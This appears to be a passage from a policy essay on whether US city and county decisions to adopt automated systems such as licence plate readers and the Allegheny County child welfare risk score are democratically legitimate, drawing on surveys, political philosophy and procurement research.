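# Democratic legitimacy of local government decisions to adopt automated systems

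## What do local governments automate, and who decides?

Local governments in the United States run police forces, child protection offices, roads and water systems, and they buy automated systems for a growing share of this work. These systems are software, with or without machine learning, that detects, scores, predicts, recommends or decides. A city council or county board usually controls the funding. The people a system watches or scores rarely have a direct part in the decision to buy it, and some object. Their objections raise the question of whether the decision is legitimate, which means roughly whether an elected body has the right to bind people who disagree. Most recent disputes concern licence plate readers in the United States, but cities and counties automate much more than that, and the systems differ in whom they affect and how easily residents can avoid them.

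### Four kinds of system

Street surveillance causes most of the arguments. Police value plate readers, roadside cameras that record passing licence plates with the time and place in a searchable database, for solving crimes. Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) reports that since the federal immigration crackdown, residents of various cities have asked their leaders to drop the readers because they fear mass surveillance and think local data may be helping deportations. Flock Safety sells the system at issue in most of these disputes. According to a resolution drafted for Bloomington, Indiana, which had roughly 40 of the cameras, the company's network includes more than 80,000 cameras in over 5,000 communities.

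In spring 2024, CLOSUP (2025), a University of Michigan research centre, surveyed officials in Michigan jurisdictions that fund police, including all 83 counties. At that time, 26% of police agencies used plate readers and 10% used facial recognition, according to Route Fifty's *Survey* (2025).

A plate reader records everyone who drives past, including visitors, and the only way to avoid it is to take another road or leave the car at home. In the National Policing Institute's *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers*, a September 2026 survey of 1,435 US adults, 11.6% said that worry about the cameras had influenced which route they took or whether they made a trip in the previous twelve months.

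Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has 1.2 million people and includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk score based on county records in child protection since August 2016. When someone reports suspected neglect, a call screener must recommend whether to send an investigator. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses linked records, such as jail bookings, publicly funded mental health treatment and earlier child protection cases, to estimate the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. The screener normally sees a score from 1 to 20. The default is to investigate if the score is 18 to 20 and the household has a child under 16, and not to investigate if the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do.

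Families in Allegheny County cannot opt out of being scored. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), screeners must generate the score before they finalise a decision, and it covers every child in the household, including those nobody has reported as victims. The burden falls on people with a history in public systems, because the county cannot score a family if it holds only basic facts such as age and address. In *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), carried by the Pulitzer Center, the Associated Press found that families and their lawyers do not learn the score. Erin Dalton, the county's human services director, told the reporters that disclosure could discourage people from seeking services they need.

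The county has a reasonable case for using the tool. Before 2016, its screeners sent investigators to almost half of the lowest-risk cases and turned away one in four of the highest-risk ones, by the model's own measure of risk. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared reports before and after adoption. Reports involving Black children had been 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving White children, and the gap shrank by 3.3 points. Two of the paper's three authors helped build the tool. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, whose work the Associated Press obtained, found that in the first two years the scores alone would have marked 32.5% of Black children for a "mandatory" investigation, compared with 20.8% of White children. Both findings can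 be true because the first concerns what screeners did with the scores and the second concerns what the software would have done without the screeners.

Speed and red-light cameras are more selective. They usually photograph a vehicle only when a sensor detects it speeding or running a red light, and the owner gets a fine in the post. In Washington, DC, the fines carry no licence points, and they reach commuters from Maryland and Virginia, who cannot vote in the city. Drivers can avoid the fines by obeying the rules, but that does not stop a plate reader from recording them. In a local television poll, 56% wanted the cameras removed, according to Guessing Headlights' *We are Taxed So Heavily in This Country*, though the poll is thin evidence.

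Chatbots and office tools are the least conspicuous kind. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, cite Dubai, Seoul and Singapore for chatbots that answer enquiries from the public and software that processes documents for staff. In 2025, researchers asked Detroit residents about a modest system that would translate government documents and help people find what they need on city websites. Residents can avoid a chatbot as long as the city also has staff answering the telephone. Office tools are harder to avoid because residents can't easily tell when a clerk has used one. In a MissionSquare Research Institute survey of 2,000 state and local government employees, 46% said they used AI tools at work and 17% said they used them daily. ICMA, the association of city and county managers, published the survey as sponsored content.

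### Who holds the power

Most American cities follow one of two plans. Under the mayor–council plan, voters elect a mayor who runs the administration and usually appoints the department heads, while an elected council passes local laws and the budget. Under the council–manager plan, the council hires a professional manager to run the departments, and the mayor may be little more than the council's chair. Counties have an elected board, whose members have titles such as commissioner or supervisor, and some also have an elected executive. In most states, voters also elect the sheriff. A county board can therefore limit a sheriff's budget, but it generally cannot dismiss the sheriff or direct investigations, as a city manager could with a police chief.

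Department heads have more influence over automated systems than their rank suggests. A police chief or human services director usually identifies the need, recommends the vendor and writes the rules for staff. Goldsmith and Yang argue that AI moves discretion (an official's freedom to choose whether and how to act) between levels of an organisation rather than simply removing it. With the Allegheny tool, screeners lost some discretion when the software began to set defaults. The department's leaders gained some, because they drove the policies that turn a score into a default and have changed them over time, with input from frontline staff. State law also limits the tool's role. Pennsylvania counties run child protection under state supervision and must investigate every report that alleges abuse as the state defines it, so the score affects only the remaining reports, which mostly allege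 neglect.

### From a department's request to a vote

An ordinary purchase starts when a department's staff write down what they need and what it may cost. For a larger contract, the government publishes a request for proposals, and a committee compares the bids. Allegheny County did this in 2014 for its child welfare tool, received 15 proposals and chose a team led from Auckland University of Technology. Lawyers and budget staff then check the contract, and the mayor's or manager's office places it on the agenda of the council or board. Contracts below a set value (the cost threshold) may not need a vote, and there are other ways to bypass a vote.

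Many councils send a contract to a committee before the full council votes. In Cleveland, the council's safety committee rejected an extension of the city's contract for Flock cameras. About a week before the final vote, it reversed itself and backed a six-month renewal, which went to the full council on 15 July 2026. The contract had expired on 29 June, but the cameras had stayed on, according to Axios' *Cleveland's final vote on Flock* (2026). Committee members can question a police chief at length, and their refusal can stop a purchase or force a shorter term.

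Many contracts that reach the full council go on the consent agenda, a list of items that members pass in a single vote without discussion. This keeps meetings to a manageable length, since each may have dozens of minor contracts, minutes and licences to approve. Any item can come off the list for separate debate, usually when a member asks.

Marshalltown, Iowa, shows what can change when a council takes a contract off its consent agenda. In February 2026 its police department sought another year of Flock service at $190,000, bringing the two-year cost to $380,000. The deal added 26 plate readers to the existing 32, along with four cameras that staff can pan and zoom and eight that show live views of busy junctions. The council had discussed the contract at earlier meetings, and the renewal was on the consent agenda. Times-Republican's *Council authorizes Flock contract after pulling item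 from consent agenda* reports that, once the item was removed, a resident asked the council to use a clause that let it leave the contract with 30 days' notice. The resident cited Mountain View, California, where a nationwide search setting had been on without the police department's knowledge. Councillor Gary Thompson answered that people outside their homes are in the public eye. The police chief said there had been no enquiries from immigration authorities and that every search could be audited. The council approved the contract 6 to 1, with Marco Yepez-Gomez against. Removing the item from the consent agenda didn't change the result, but it put the objections, the chief's answers and one councillor's dissent on the public record.

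Those residents spoke during public comment, when anyone may briefly address the council. State open-meeting laws generally require councils to meet in public and make their records available. Seattle allows each speaker two minutes and Ann Arbor, Michigan, allows three, according to *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues, 2026). The study's transcripts contain 734 comments from 54 Ann Arbor meetings and 1,484 from 56 Seattle meetings, or about 14 and 27 a meeting, on every subject the cities deal with. Council members may still vote as they had planned. Some residents also don't know the procedure. Of the 72 residents of the two cities in the study, 53% correctly answered a question about how council meetings work before they used the team's software for reading comments.

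### What residents know and want

Residents also need to know that a system exists before they can speak about it at a meeting. *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (Lin, Schwanke, Farzan and colleagues, 2023) tested this awareness in the county that runs the child welfare score. The researchers emailed 7,982 members of a University of Pittsburgh research registry and received 1,566 completed questionnaires between 15 April and 4 May 2021, a response rate of 19.6%. Registry members are volunteers, so this was a non-probability panel and no margin of error applies. The researchers weighted the answers to match the county's adults on age, gender, ethnicity, education and income, but weighting cannot remove every difference between volunteers and their neighbours. People who sign up for university research probably follow public affairs more closely than most.

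Even so, only 8% said they had heard of a public algorithm that the city or county used, and another 25% were unsure. When the researchers instead showed a list of local systems, 52% recognised the smart traffic lights and 29% the predictive policing tool, while 34% recognised none. So about two thirds knew of at least one system, but perhaps few of them thought of a traffic light as an algorithm. The child welfare score was among the less familiar systems, although it had launched nearly five years earlier and the county had held six community and stakeholder meetings about it.

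Concern was far more common than knowledge. Among respondents, 73% worried that little is disclosed about how an algorithm works, 65% that the public would be too little involved in creating and maintaining the tools, and 65% that outsiders such as the police could access the data. Respondents were reacting to ready-made statements of worry, a format that tends to draw agreement, so I trust the order of these figures more than their size. Approval varied by field, with 71% agreeing that governments should use algorithms in transport, 55% in public health, and 37% in both criminal justice and social services.

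Non-White respondents were also 1.87 times as likely as White respondents to know of a public algorithm, and two to three times as likely to disagree strongly with its use across fields. In criminal justice, 17% to 21% of the non-White groups disagreed strongly, compared with 7% of White respondents. The figures were 11% to 15% against 4% in public housing, and 11% to 13% against 6% in social services. Strong opposition was a minority view in every group, but it was most common among people more likely to have encountered the systems.

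These findings describe 2021, before ChatGPT and before plate readers became national news. The closest recent counterpart is the Detroit Metro Area Communities Study's *DMACS Wave 22 Toplines* (2025), which reports answers from 2,158 Detroit residents between August and October 2025. The panel began as a random sample of addresses, and 69.2% of those invited responded, so it is more reliable than the Allegheny survey. Each person answered questions about one of five possible uses of AI by the city. Support was 57% for finding missing children, 38% for monitoring neighbourhood upkeep, 38% for identifying crime suspects (with facial recognition as the example), 34% for the website helper and 30% for managing water.

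*Detroiters' Cautious and Conditional Support for Artificial Intelligence in Local Government* (Ha, Fan and Ostfeld, 2026) concludes that residents distinguish sharply between protective and punitive uses, but its survey results only partly support this. Finding missing children clearly drew more support than other uses. However, facial recognition for suspects drew as much support as spotting cracked pavements, and opposition to it (39%) was barely higher than opposition to AI in the waterworks (37%). Only about 430 people answered on each use, which raises the margin of error from about 3 points for the whole survey to between 6 and 7. A firmer result is that 64% would not let the city use their personal data from government records to make a tool more accurate, while 22% would.

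The Detroit researchers did not repeat the Allegheny question about awareness. The closest figure comes from a national survey about one product. *What the Flock?* (2026), by the progressive polling group Navigator Research, found that 61% of Americans had heard of Flock cameras. That figure reflects news coverage of a single brand, so it is weak evidence of whether people know about a risk score in their own county.

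Support for plate readers also depends on the question, so a council that asks whether residents want them may get a different answer from one that asks whether to switch them off. In a National Policing Institute survey, 54.4% of respondents opposed police use of the cameras in their community and 34.6% supported it, but about six in ten would keep existing programmes, according to Police1's *6 in 10 favor keeping existing police ALPR programs despite broader opposition*. In the same survey, 88.3% accepted the cameras for finding missing or abducted children and 17.7% for monitoring protests. A survey that Flock commissioned in Cleveland, which Axios reported before the council's vote, found that 55% of residents supported plate readers.

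## What would make such a decision legitimate?

### Lawful, legitimate and accepted

When residents challenge a camera contract, the city's lawyer can usually tell them whether it is legal, meaning that the council had the power to sign it and followed the required steps. That leaves open whether the council had the right to bind people who disagree (normative legitimacy) and whether people believe it had that right (sociological legitimacy). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the sociologist Max Weber counted trust in legality among the main sources of that belief, along with long custom and faith in a particular leader. So a lawyer's assurance may persuade residents to accept a contract without showing that the council was entitled to sign it.

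Whether a practice is lawful, whether it is normatively legitimate and whether the public believes it legitimate can have different answers in a single case. In April 2014 news broke that the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Office had watched the whole city of Compton, California, from an aircraft. In *Democratic Policing* (2015), the New York University legal scholars Friedman and Ponomarenko count the flights among the signs that American policing lacks democratic control. Police forces mostly rely on broad authority to enforce the criminal law, which legislatures granted long before anyone could imagine surveillance of that kind. The flights may therefore have been lawful. Their normative legitimacy is much weaker if, as Friedman and Ponomarenko argue, an old general power cannot cover a new method by implication. People who didn't know about the flights had no view of their legitimacy, so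 public concern arose only after the news reports.

A council may also break the law without losing much of its right to decide, for example by posting its agenda an hour late. Starke and Lünich (2020) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* that people may see an automated system as illegitimate even when it produces good decisions openly and fairly.

People's beliefs are still evidence of whether a decision is legitimate. The political theorist David Beetham held that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which is a stricter standard than whether they approve of it. The philosopher Tommie Shelby adds that oppressed minorities often see institutions as illegitimate because they rightly see the social order as unjust. The stronger opposition among non-White respondents in the Allegheny County survey could therefore point to a real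 defect in legitimacy, although the percentages alone can't establish one.

### Can each person consent?

The most familiar source of legitimacy is the consent of the governed. John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690) that nobody can come under another's political power without their own consent. Few people have ever consented explicitly, so Locke allowed for tacit consent. Anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or is "barely travelling freely on the highway" thereby agrees to obey its laws. On this view, a motorist who uses a city's streets would accept its rules, including its use of license plate readers. But Locke also held that an obligation based only on tacit consent lasts only as long as the person is using the land or road, which makes it hard to justify keeping a record of the trip after the driver has gone home.

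Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, replied that we can infer consent only where a person believes the matter "depends on his choice". A poor labourer who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages is not free to leave the country. Hume argued that saying he consents by staying is like saying that a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule because he could jump into the sea. Hume still called consent the best and most sacred foundation of government, but he thought it had hardly ever existed.

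In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons gives five conditions for silence to count as consent. In his example, a chairman proposes moving a board meeting to Tuesday and asks, "Any objections?" The members consent by saying nothing. For such silence to count, people must know that someone is asking for their consent. They must have a reasonable time to object and know how to do it, and they must know when that time ends. Objecting must be reasonably easy, and it must not seriously harm the objector. If members could object only by resigning and losing the company's benefits, their silence would not be consent.

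A council's consent agenda comes close to meeting these conditions for the council members themselves. Any of them can easily object, so their silence is a form of agreement, but residents who have never heard of the item have not agreed to it.

A driver who passes a plate reader is in a similar position. Often the driver doesn't know the camera is there, nobody has set a time for objections, and if the driver takes a detour to avoid the camera, nobody learns of the objection.

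Consent fails to justify scoring benefit claims for a different reason. A housing agency might run a fraud model on every application and put a consent box on the form. An applicant who knows about the model and ticks the box seems to give express consent. But if refusing means going without help with the rent, the choice isn't free in the sense that Simmons requires. Simmons allows that coerced consent might be called genuine but not binding, and either way it creates no obligation. Families in Allegheny County don't even have a box to tick, so they are further from consenting.

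Defenders of plate readers have a better argument, that the cameras don't need consent at all. Simmons defines consent as giving someone a special right to act where only the person consenting is normally free to act. Anyone may look at a number plate on a public road, so on this view the driver has no special right to give. The Marshalltown councillor who said that people outside their homes are in the public eye was making roughly this point. The argument is strong for a single glance but weaker for a searchable record of many trips, which no passer-by could compile. The disagreement over cameras is largely about whether that difference matters.

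Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit Consent and Political Legitimacy*, tries to defend tacit consent by defining it as the absence of active dissent instead of tying it to residence. Officials who say that nobody objected rely on a similar idea. But silence can come from ignorance, which was common in the Allegheny County survey.

### What could a community's consent mean?

If every resident had to agree, one refusal would stop any purchase. Locke thought unanimity almost impossible, given illness, business and differing opinions. He argued that people consent once, to form a community, and thereby agree to accept the majority's later decisions. Simmons finds this paradoxical, because consent theory began with the idea that only my own agreement can bind me, yet majority consent binds people who never agreed. A founding contract might explain why its signatories must accept the majority's choice, but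 today's residents of an American city didn't sign one.

Voting in a local election does not fill the gap either. Simmons observes that most people probably register and vote with little awareness of taking part in anything like a contract and no intention of consenting. He also distinguishes consent as an act from consent as an attitude, such as approval, which gives nobody a new right. Flock's survey in Cleveland measured approval, which a council should want to know about, but residents did not authorise a contract by answering a pollster. Polls that show opposition also measure only an attitude.

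Some philosophers turn to hypothetical consent. Immanuel Kant's test was whether everyone could have consented to a law, even if they had not. John Rawls asked whether citizens, as reasonable and rational people, could endorse the essentials of the constitution under which the state uses its power. Simmons objects that hypothetical consent may show that an arrangement is good, but only actual consent gives a particular government the right to impose it. Hypothetical consent is also dangerous in practice, because a council can always imagine reasonable residents who agree with it.

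A looser idea of consent remains. The political theorist Bernard Manin argued that legitimacy comes from the participation of all instead of the will of all. In this sense, a community consents when a body that residents can elect and remove makes a decision through a process they could influence, and when they can later reverse that decision. Simmons would rightly call this a metaphor. The word "consent" then adds nothing, and legitimacy depends entirely on what the process is like.

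### What the process has to do

The philosopher Thomas Christiano, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that discussion and voting under the right conditions make a result legitimate, whatever the result is. His reason is that people have no shared standard for judging results. One resident thinks mainly about stolen cars and another about being tracked, and they would not agree on how to weigh the two. A vote among equals lets them settle the matter without either having to concede. David Estlund, another philosopher, answers that flipping a coin is also fair. Christiano can reply that a coin flip gives no weight to anyone's opinion, while only democracy publicly treats people as equals. That seems a good reply, but a purely procedural account still gives little reason to object to a fair vote by nine people who have read nothing.

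Estlund himself holds that the procedure should also tend to decide well. It must be better than random, the best available or close to it, and defensible in terms that every "qualified" point of view could accept. The best-known argument that majorities tend to be right is the Condorcet jury theorem. If nine council members judge independently and each has a 60% chance of picking the better of two options, the majority will pick it about 73% of the time. If each member has only a 40% chance, the majority will pick it about 27% of the time.

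The margin of the vote matters too. If both options were equally likely to be better at the outset and each member is right 60% of the time, an option that wins 5–4 is 60% likely to be better, the same as if one member had chosen it alone. An option that wins 7–2 is about 88% likely to be better. These figures assume that members judge independently, which they don't if all nine have heard the same police chief and watched the same vendor's presentation. A narrow vote by a badly informed council is therefore weak evidence of a good decision, however democratic the process.

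Estlund's account is hard to apply when people disagree about which decision is "better". Council members who agree on how many cars were recovered may still disagree about how much loss of privacy each recovery justifies. The philosopher Fabienne Peter argues that the evidence often leaves political decisions undetermined in this way. It is also unclear who decides which points of view are qualified. Estlund's account works best on narrower questions, such as whether a council asked for evidence and compared alternatives before it voted.

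Jürgen Habermas puts public discussion at the centre of legitimacy. On his account, open public argument informs the formal decisions of councils and legislatures, which direct an administration bound by law. The discussion confers legitimacy only because "citizens expect its results to have a reasonable quality". So Habermas, like Estlund, cares about both the procedure and the outcome. The legitimacy of a camera contract would depend partly on whether the police chief had to answer objections, and whether a good objection could have changed the plan.

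Yet Habermas also hopes for decisions that everyone has reasons to endorse, and real discussion often doesn't produce them. In *The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis from the Université de Montréal, Mushkani (2026) had residents rate and rank images of streets and discuss them in small groups. Structured discussion brought people closer on some criteria but not on others, and they agreed less about whether a street was inclusive than about some of its more visible features. The groups were small, the larger having 28 people, and rating streets has lower stakes than policing them. If people still disagree when the stakes are low, a council that waits for consensus on plate readers may never reach a decision.

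Political scientists who study the European Union sort these concerns differently. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from responding to citizens who take part, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how accountable, open and competent the process that connects input to output is. In these terms, residents who say nobody asked them are complaining about input. A police chief who cites solved crimes is making an output argument, and one who says every search can be audited, as Marshalltown's did, is making a throughput argument.

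However, the scheme does not specify how many solved burglaries would make up for a skipped hearing, or whether any number would. Rawls and the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raised a related objection to utilitarian theories, which judge a state by the total benefits it produces. Such theories may convince the people who gain, but they contain no argument that would convince the people who lose. For example, a city's clearance rate is little comfort to someone whom police stop because a camera misread a plate.

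### Power, and accepting defeat

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on urban policy, proposed a ladder of eight rungs that ranks public participation by how much power it gives people. The lowest two, manipulation and therapy, are ways of managing residents while appearing to involve them. Arnstein called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because residents may hear and be heard but officials still decide. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. A typical public comment session is consultation, and an advisory board whose recommendations the council may reject is usually placation. Mushkani draws on the ladder to argue that residents need actual power over urban AI as well as information about it.

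Arnstein's ladder is very good for identifying empty consultation, but less useful for deciding who should hold power, since the residents who turn up may not resemble the rest. A neighbourhood association with full control could reject cameras that most of its neighbours want, or accept them only if they are installed on someone else's street. An elected council is at least accountable to residents who never attend a meeting.

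Another standard is whether people who did not get their way are willing to accept the decision as legitimate. Political scientists, including Christopher Anderson and colleagues, call this willingness losers' consent. Democracies need a good deal of it, because every contested vote produces losers who must live with the result. This gives a council a practical reason to treat objectors well, since people seem to care whether a process was fair as well as whether they won.

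But officials can raise acceptance without conceding anything. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with 181 people in which hearing other participants' recorded experiences made decisions seem more legitimate, although every decision went against the participant's stated preference. Understanding one's opponents has value, but a city could use the same method to make residents feel better about a contract it had already signed. Losers' consent is therefore a fallible sign of legitimacy, and a council shouldn't treat it as the goal.

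### Deciding before the police act

Friedman and Ponomarenko apply the argument to police departments. They claim that a police agency may use a practice such as surveillance only if it has sufficient democratic authorisation, which could be a specific law or a rule that the agency publishes in draft and revises after public comment. Most American forces have 25 officers or fewer, so they accept that small towns may need simpler methods. Ponomarenko and Friedman's later chapter, *Democratic Accountability and Policing*, calls this "front-end" accountability, in which the public has a say over the rules, as distinct from "back-end" accountability, which begins after something has gone wrong.

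In their view, courts can't do the front-end job because judges mostly rule on whether the police violated the Constitution in a case that has already happened. Judges seldom ask whether a practice works, what harm it does or whether it is worth the money, the questions people ask about any other public agency.

Friedman and Ponomarenko raise the main difficulty themselves, which is that elected bodies don't much want to regulate the police because voters may blame them if crime goes up. They are also reluctant because the political machines that once controlled city police left a record of corruption, and departments were given more independence as the remedy. So if councils are required to vote, they may quickly approve whatever the police chief proposes. Friedman and Ponomarenko want courts to push elected bodies to regulate by refusing to defer to practices that lack authorisation and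 giving more protection to those that have it. That could work, but if courts are more lenient towards practices that have been voted on, a council that approves everything could make a bad policy harder to challenge.

The argument concerns American policing and rests on the special danger of force and surveillance. It extends to a child protection score, which can influence whether an investigator visits a family. It applies much less to a chatbot that answers questions about rubbish collection, where a published budget line and a telephone alternative may be enough.

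### Six tests

These accounts define legitimacy differently but share many practical requirements. Six tests cover most of these. The tests apply more strictly as a system becomes harder to avoid and its mistakes more damaging.

| Test | A decision passes if |
|---|---|
| Authorisation | a body that answers to voters has the legal power to approve this particular system, and has done so |
| Notice | residents can find out what the system does, what it costs and whom it affects, in time to act |
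| Real choice | the decision-makers can still refuse, or choose something smaller, at a bearable cost |
| Fair hearing | objectors can put their case on equal terms to people who might be persuaded, and receive reasons in reply |
| Rights limits | the rules protect each person's basic rights and treat groups differently only for good reasons, however large the majority |
| Revocability | a later vote can end the system and its data collection at a bearable cost |

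The requirement of authorisation comes most directly from Friedman and Ponomarenko, and Locke's argument for majority rule also supports it, even without his founding contract. Notice and real choice are among the conditions Simmons sets for treating silence as consent. A single resident can't meet those conditions on a public road, but a council and its public can. Throughput legitimacy also requires notice, and Estlund gives another reason for real choice, which is that evidence can't affect the decision of a council that cannot refuse. Fair hearing has the widest support. Christiano requires it because people should count as equals, and Habermas because objections should be able to change minds. Anderson and colleagues' idea of losers' consent suggests that it also helps people accept decisions they opposed.

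Other sources support rights limits. Locke held that a government that oversteps natural law loses its legitimacy even if people have consented to it. Rawls's principle makes the constitution's essentials a condition of legitimate power. Friedman and Ponomarenko require policing to respect the majority and the rule of law, which in their account includes treating people alike unless there is a rational ground for doing otherwise. Christiano's principle of equality supports revocability, because today's minority should be able to become tomorrow's majority and undo the decision. Revocability also fits Estlund's view, since a procedure that can correct its mistakes should do better over time. Mushkani asks cities to re-commission AI systems periodically, which would make the opportunity to revoke them routine.

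Some conflicts between accounts remain. On a purely procedural view, a fair vote settles the matter, so limits based on rights look like a minority's veto unless those rights are themselves part of a fair procedure. Freedom of speech and association clearly are, but freedom from having one's trips recorded is more debatable. Notice also conflicts with police secrecy, which Friedman and Ponomarenko accept where operations depend on it. That might cover the location of a hidden camera during an investigation, but hardly the existence of a city-wide network.

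Supporters of output legitimacy can fairly object that none of the six tests requires the system to work. Evidence about results does matter to two of them, real choice before the vote and revocability after it, but a useless system could still pass all six for a while. Making good results a condition of the right to decide would be worse, though, because nobody could tell whether a decision was legitimate until the results came in, and then the two sides would argue over the results.

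Arnstein's objection is that the tests require too little. A council could pass them by hearing and answering every objector, then go ahead anyway, which is still tokenism on Arnstein's ladder. Elected representation can't avoid this entirely, because someone has to decide for the people who disagree. The tests establish only what a council must do before overriding objections, and when it may override them is a harder question.

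### Forty cameras and one vote

In a hypothetical city, the council votes 5 to 4 to buy 40 license plate readers for two years. A month before the vote, the police department published an impact report that compared buying 40 readers with buying 20 or none. The council held two hearings, and the police chief answered the main objections in writing. The use policy requires the department to log every search and to delete records after 30 days unless they belong to an open case, and it forbids searches based on protest or religion. The city placed the readers according to records of car theft and can cancel on 30 days' notice. The decision passes all six tests, even though four council members and many residents are still unhappy with it.

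Suppose the chief splits the purchase into two contracts of 20 cameras, each below the cost threshold, and signs both without a council vote. The report, the hearings and the use policy are unchanged. The purchase may be legal, depending on the city's rules about splitting contracts, but it still fails the test of authorisation because nobody who answers to voters has approved the cameras. A vote on the police budget wouldn't fix this if the budget listed the cameras only as equipment.

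Or suppose the agenda says only "public safety software agreement" and the department releases its report the morning after the vote. The decision fails the test of notice, and so it also fails the test of fair hearing. Residents were allowed to speak, but they had no reason to come and, without the report, would have had nothing to discuss. Of the six tests, failing notice undermines the others most.

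The council has no real choice if the department has already signed a contract and the city owes the full two-year price whether or not the council approves. Members can still vote no, but the city would then pay for 40 cameras that it switches off. A free trial creates a milder version of the problem. The council can still refuse, but once detectives have used the cameras for six months, refusing feels like taking something away. I would not call a decision illegitimate because of a free trial alone, but a council should be wary of one.

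Fair hearing is the most contestable of the tests. If five members signed a letter promising their votes to the police union before the report came out, nothing residents said at the hearings could matter, so the decision would fail. If the same five had instead promised the cameras to voters at the last election, their votes would be just as fixed, and Habermas would still object. On a simpler view of representation, they would be keeping their word, and objectors would have had their chance during the campaign. The better view is probably that an election promise can settle whether to have cameras but leaves the number, the rules and the safeguards open, so the hearing should still be able to change those.

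Suppose the city puts all 40 cameras around one neighbourhood that has no more car theft than the others. The decision would violate rights limits even if the council approved it 9–0, because the majority would be putting the whole burden on one group without a good reason. If the neighbourhood did have most of the thefts, the placement could be within those limits, but the council would need to check whether the records show where cars go missing or only where police take reports.

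If the contract runs for five years and has no way out, it fails the test of revocability even though the vote was proper, because the next council would be bound by it. A cancellation clause is not enough by itself. If the vendor may keep the records after the cameras come down, cancelling the contract doesn't end the surveillance.

Other changes make no difference to the tests. A unanimous vote would give the decision more weight as evidence and might win it wider acceptance, but the council had the right to decide at 5–4. If a poll then finds that 60% of residents oppose the cameras, that doesn't make the decision illegitimate. It does give the council a strong reason to reconsider, which it can do with 30 days' notice.

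## How do systems get adopted without a public vote?

A police department or human services office can often start using an automated system without a council vote, and usually no rule forbids it. Most purchasing rules base the level of scrutiny on a contract's cost and how the government signs it. An automated system can be cheap or free, or another government may already have negotiated a contract for it, so a department can adopt one with very little scrutiny.

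*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how cities adopt systems without a public vote. Between December 2023 and June 2024, the researchers interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities, mostly in IT and innovation departments. They asked each person to walk through the purchase of an AI system and compared the answers with the cities' procurement handbooks. The researchers found the cities through their own contacts, and ten of the 19 employees worked for cities with more than 500,000 residents. They didn't interview council members, vendors or residents. The study is therefore good evidence that certain practices exist but weak evidence of how common they are, especially in small towns.

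### The full route

A purchase that goes out to competition tends to pass through six steps, which run roughly like this:

1. A department works out what it needs.
2. The city publishes a request for proposals, which sets out those needs and the questions vendors must answer.
3. Staff score the proposals and choose a vendor.
4. The city and the vendor negotiate a contract.
5. The council, or an official with authority to sign, approves the contract.
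6. Staff put the system into use and manage the contract.

In one of the cities, ten employees each scored every vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan, then met to pick three for live demonstrations. Employees told the researchers that standard procedures like these save time and prevent corruption.

Even the full procurement process doesn't guarantee a council vote. Some of the cities had to bring legislation to the council for every procurement contract, while others could buy without it. The usual scoring criteria also leave out what residents tend to worry about. When employees described how they judged a system, they talked about cost, security, ease of use and whether the software would work with what the city already had, and most didn't mention privacy or surveillance.

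### Six shortcuts

Many purchases skip most of these steps because they cost too little to require them. Cities usually set a low cost threshold above which a purchase needs competitive bids, and a higher one above which it needs the council's approval, where the council has a role at all. Below the low threshold, employees can often buy with a government purchasing card at their own discretion, without competing bids or a negotiated contract, and the city accepts the vendor's standard terms.

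A procurement director in the study said dollar thresholds are a way to sort projects by risk, with the most expensive considered the riskiest. This protects public money, because a city can't lose much on a small contract. But price is a poor guide to other risks, since it has little to do with how many people a system records or scores. One city in the study ran a generative AI pilot that cost $5. An IT director in another recalled an employee using a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information.

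The same director said the central IT office often couldn't see what departments had bought when they spent less than a five-figure sum. In another city, every vendor deal went through a central review, whatever the price. Three of the seven cities had also set up a separate AI review, which can cover free and cheap tools. So a city can keep its spending thresholds and still know what its departments are using, although the reviewers are staff, not elected members.

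Donations avoid the thresholds if the rules count only money spent. The best-known example is New Orleans, where the data analysis company Palantir gave the city its predictive policing technology as what it called a "philanthropic gift". The Verge reported in 2018 that the arrangement had begun in 2012 and that council members it contacted had not known of it. The city paid nothing, so the usual reason for involving the council was missing. But the police used the technology to identify people they thought likely to be involved in violence, and those people had as much at stake as if the city had paid. Cities can treat gifts differently. One employee whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed said that in her city even a donation needed a contract and a written scope of work.

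Free or cheap pilots are easier to defend. Cities generally had to sign contracts before they could try commercial AI systems, and some employees regretted the terms after problems appeared. A short trial lets a city learn how a system works before it commits much money. But a pilot also makes officials reluctant to give the system up, and a city's own rules may make it hard to stop. In October 2026, nine of the fifteen Los Angeles council members voted to veto a police pilot of Axon license plate readers, but the veto needed ten votes, so the pilot went ahead (Rainey, 2026, *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*). If the pilot had needed the council's approval, the other six members' votes would not have been enough.

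A piggyback contract lets one government join a contract that another has already put out to bid. This saves months of work, and a small city may get a better price than it could negotiate alone. The joining government skips the bidding and scoring, and Johnson and colleagues found that it often does no new negotiating either. Its council can still vote on the purchase. In Iowa, a Des Moines City Council resolution covered the purchase of plate reader software from Motorola Solutions for $157,200 over five years, through a contract held by Sourcewell, a purchasing cooperative for public bodies. The resolution set aside the city's competitive bidding rules, but the purchase still came before council members, and city staff were negotiating changes to the cooperative's terms.

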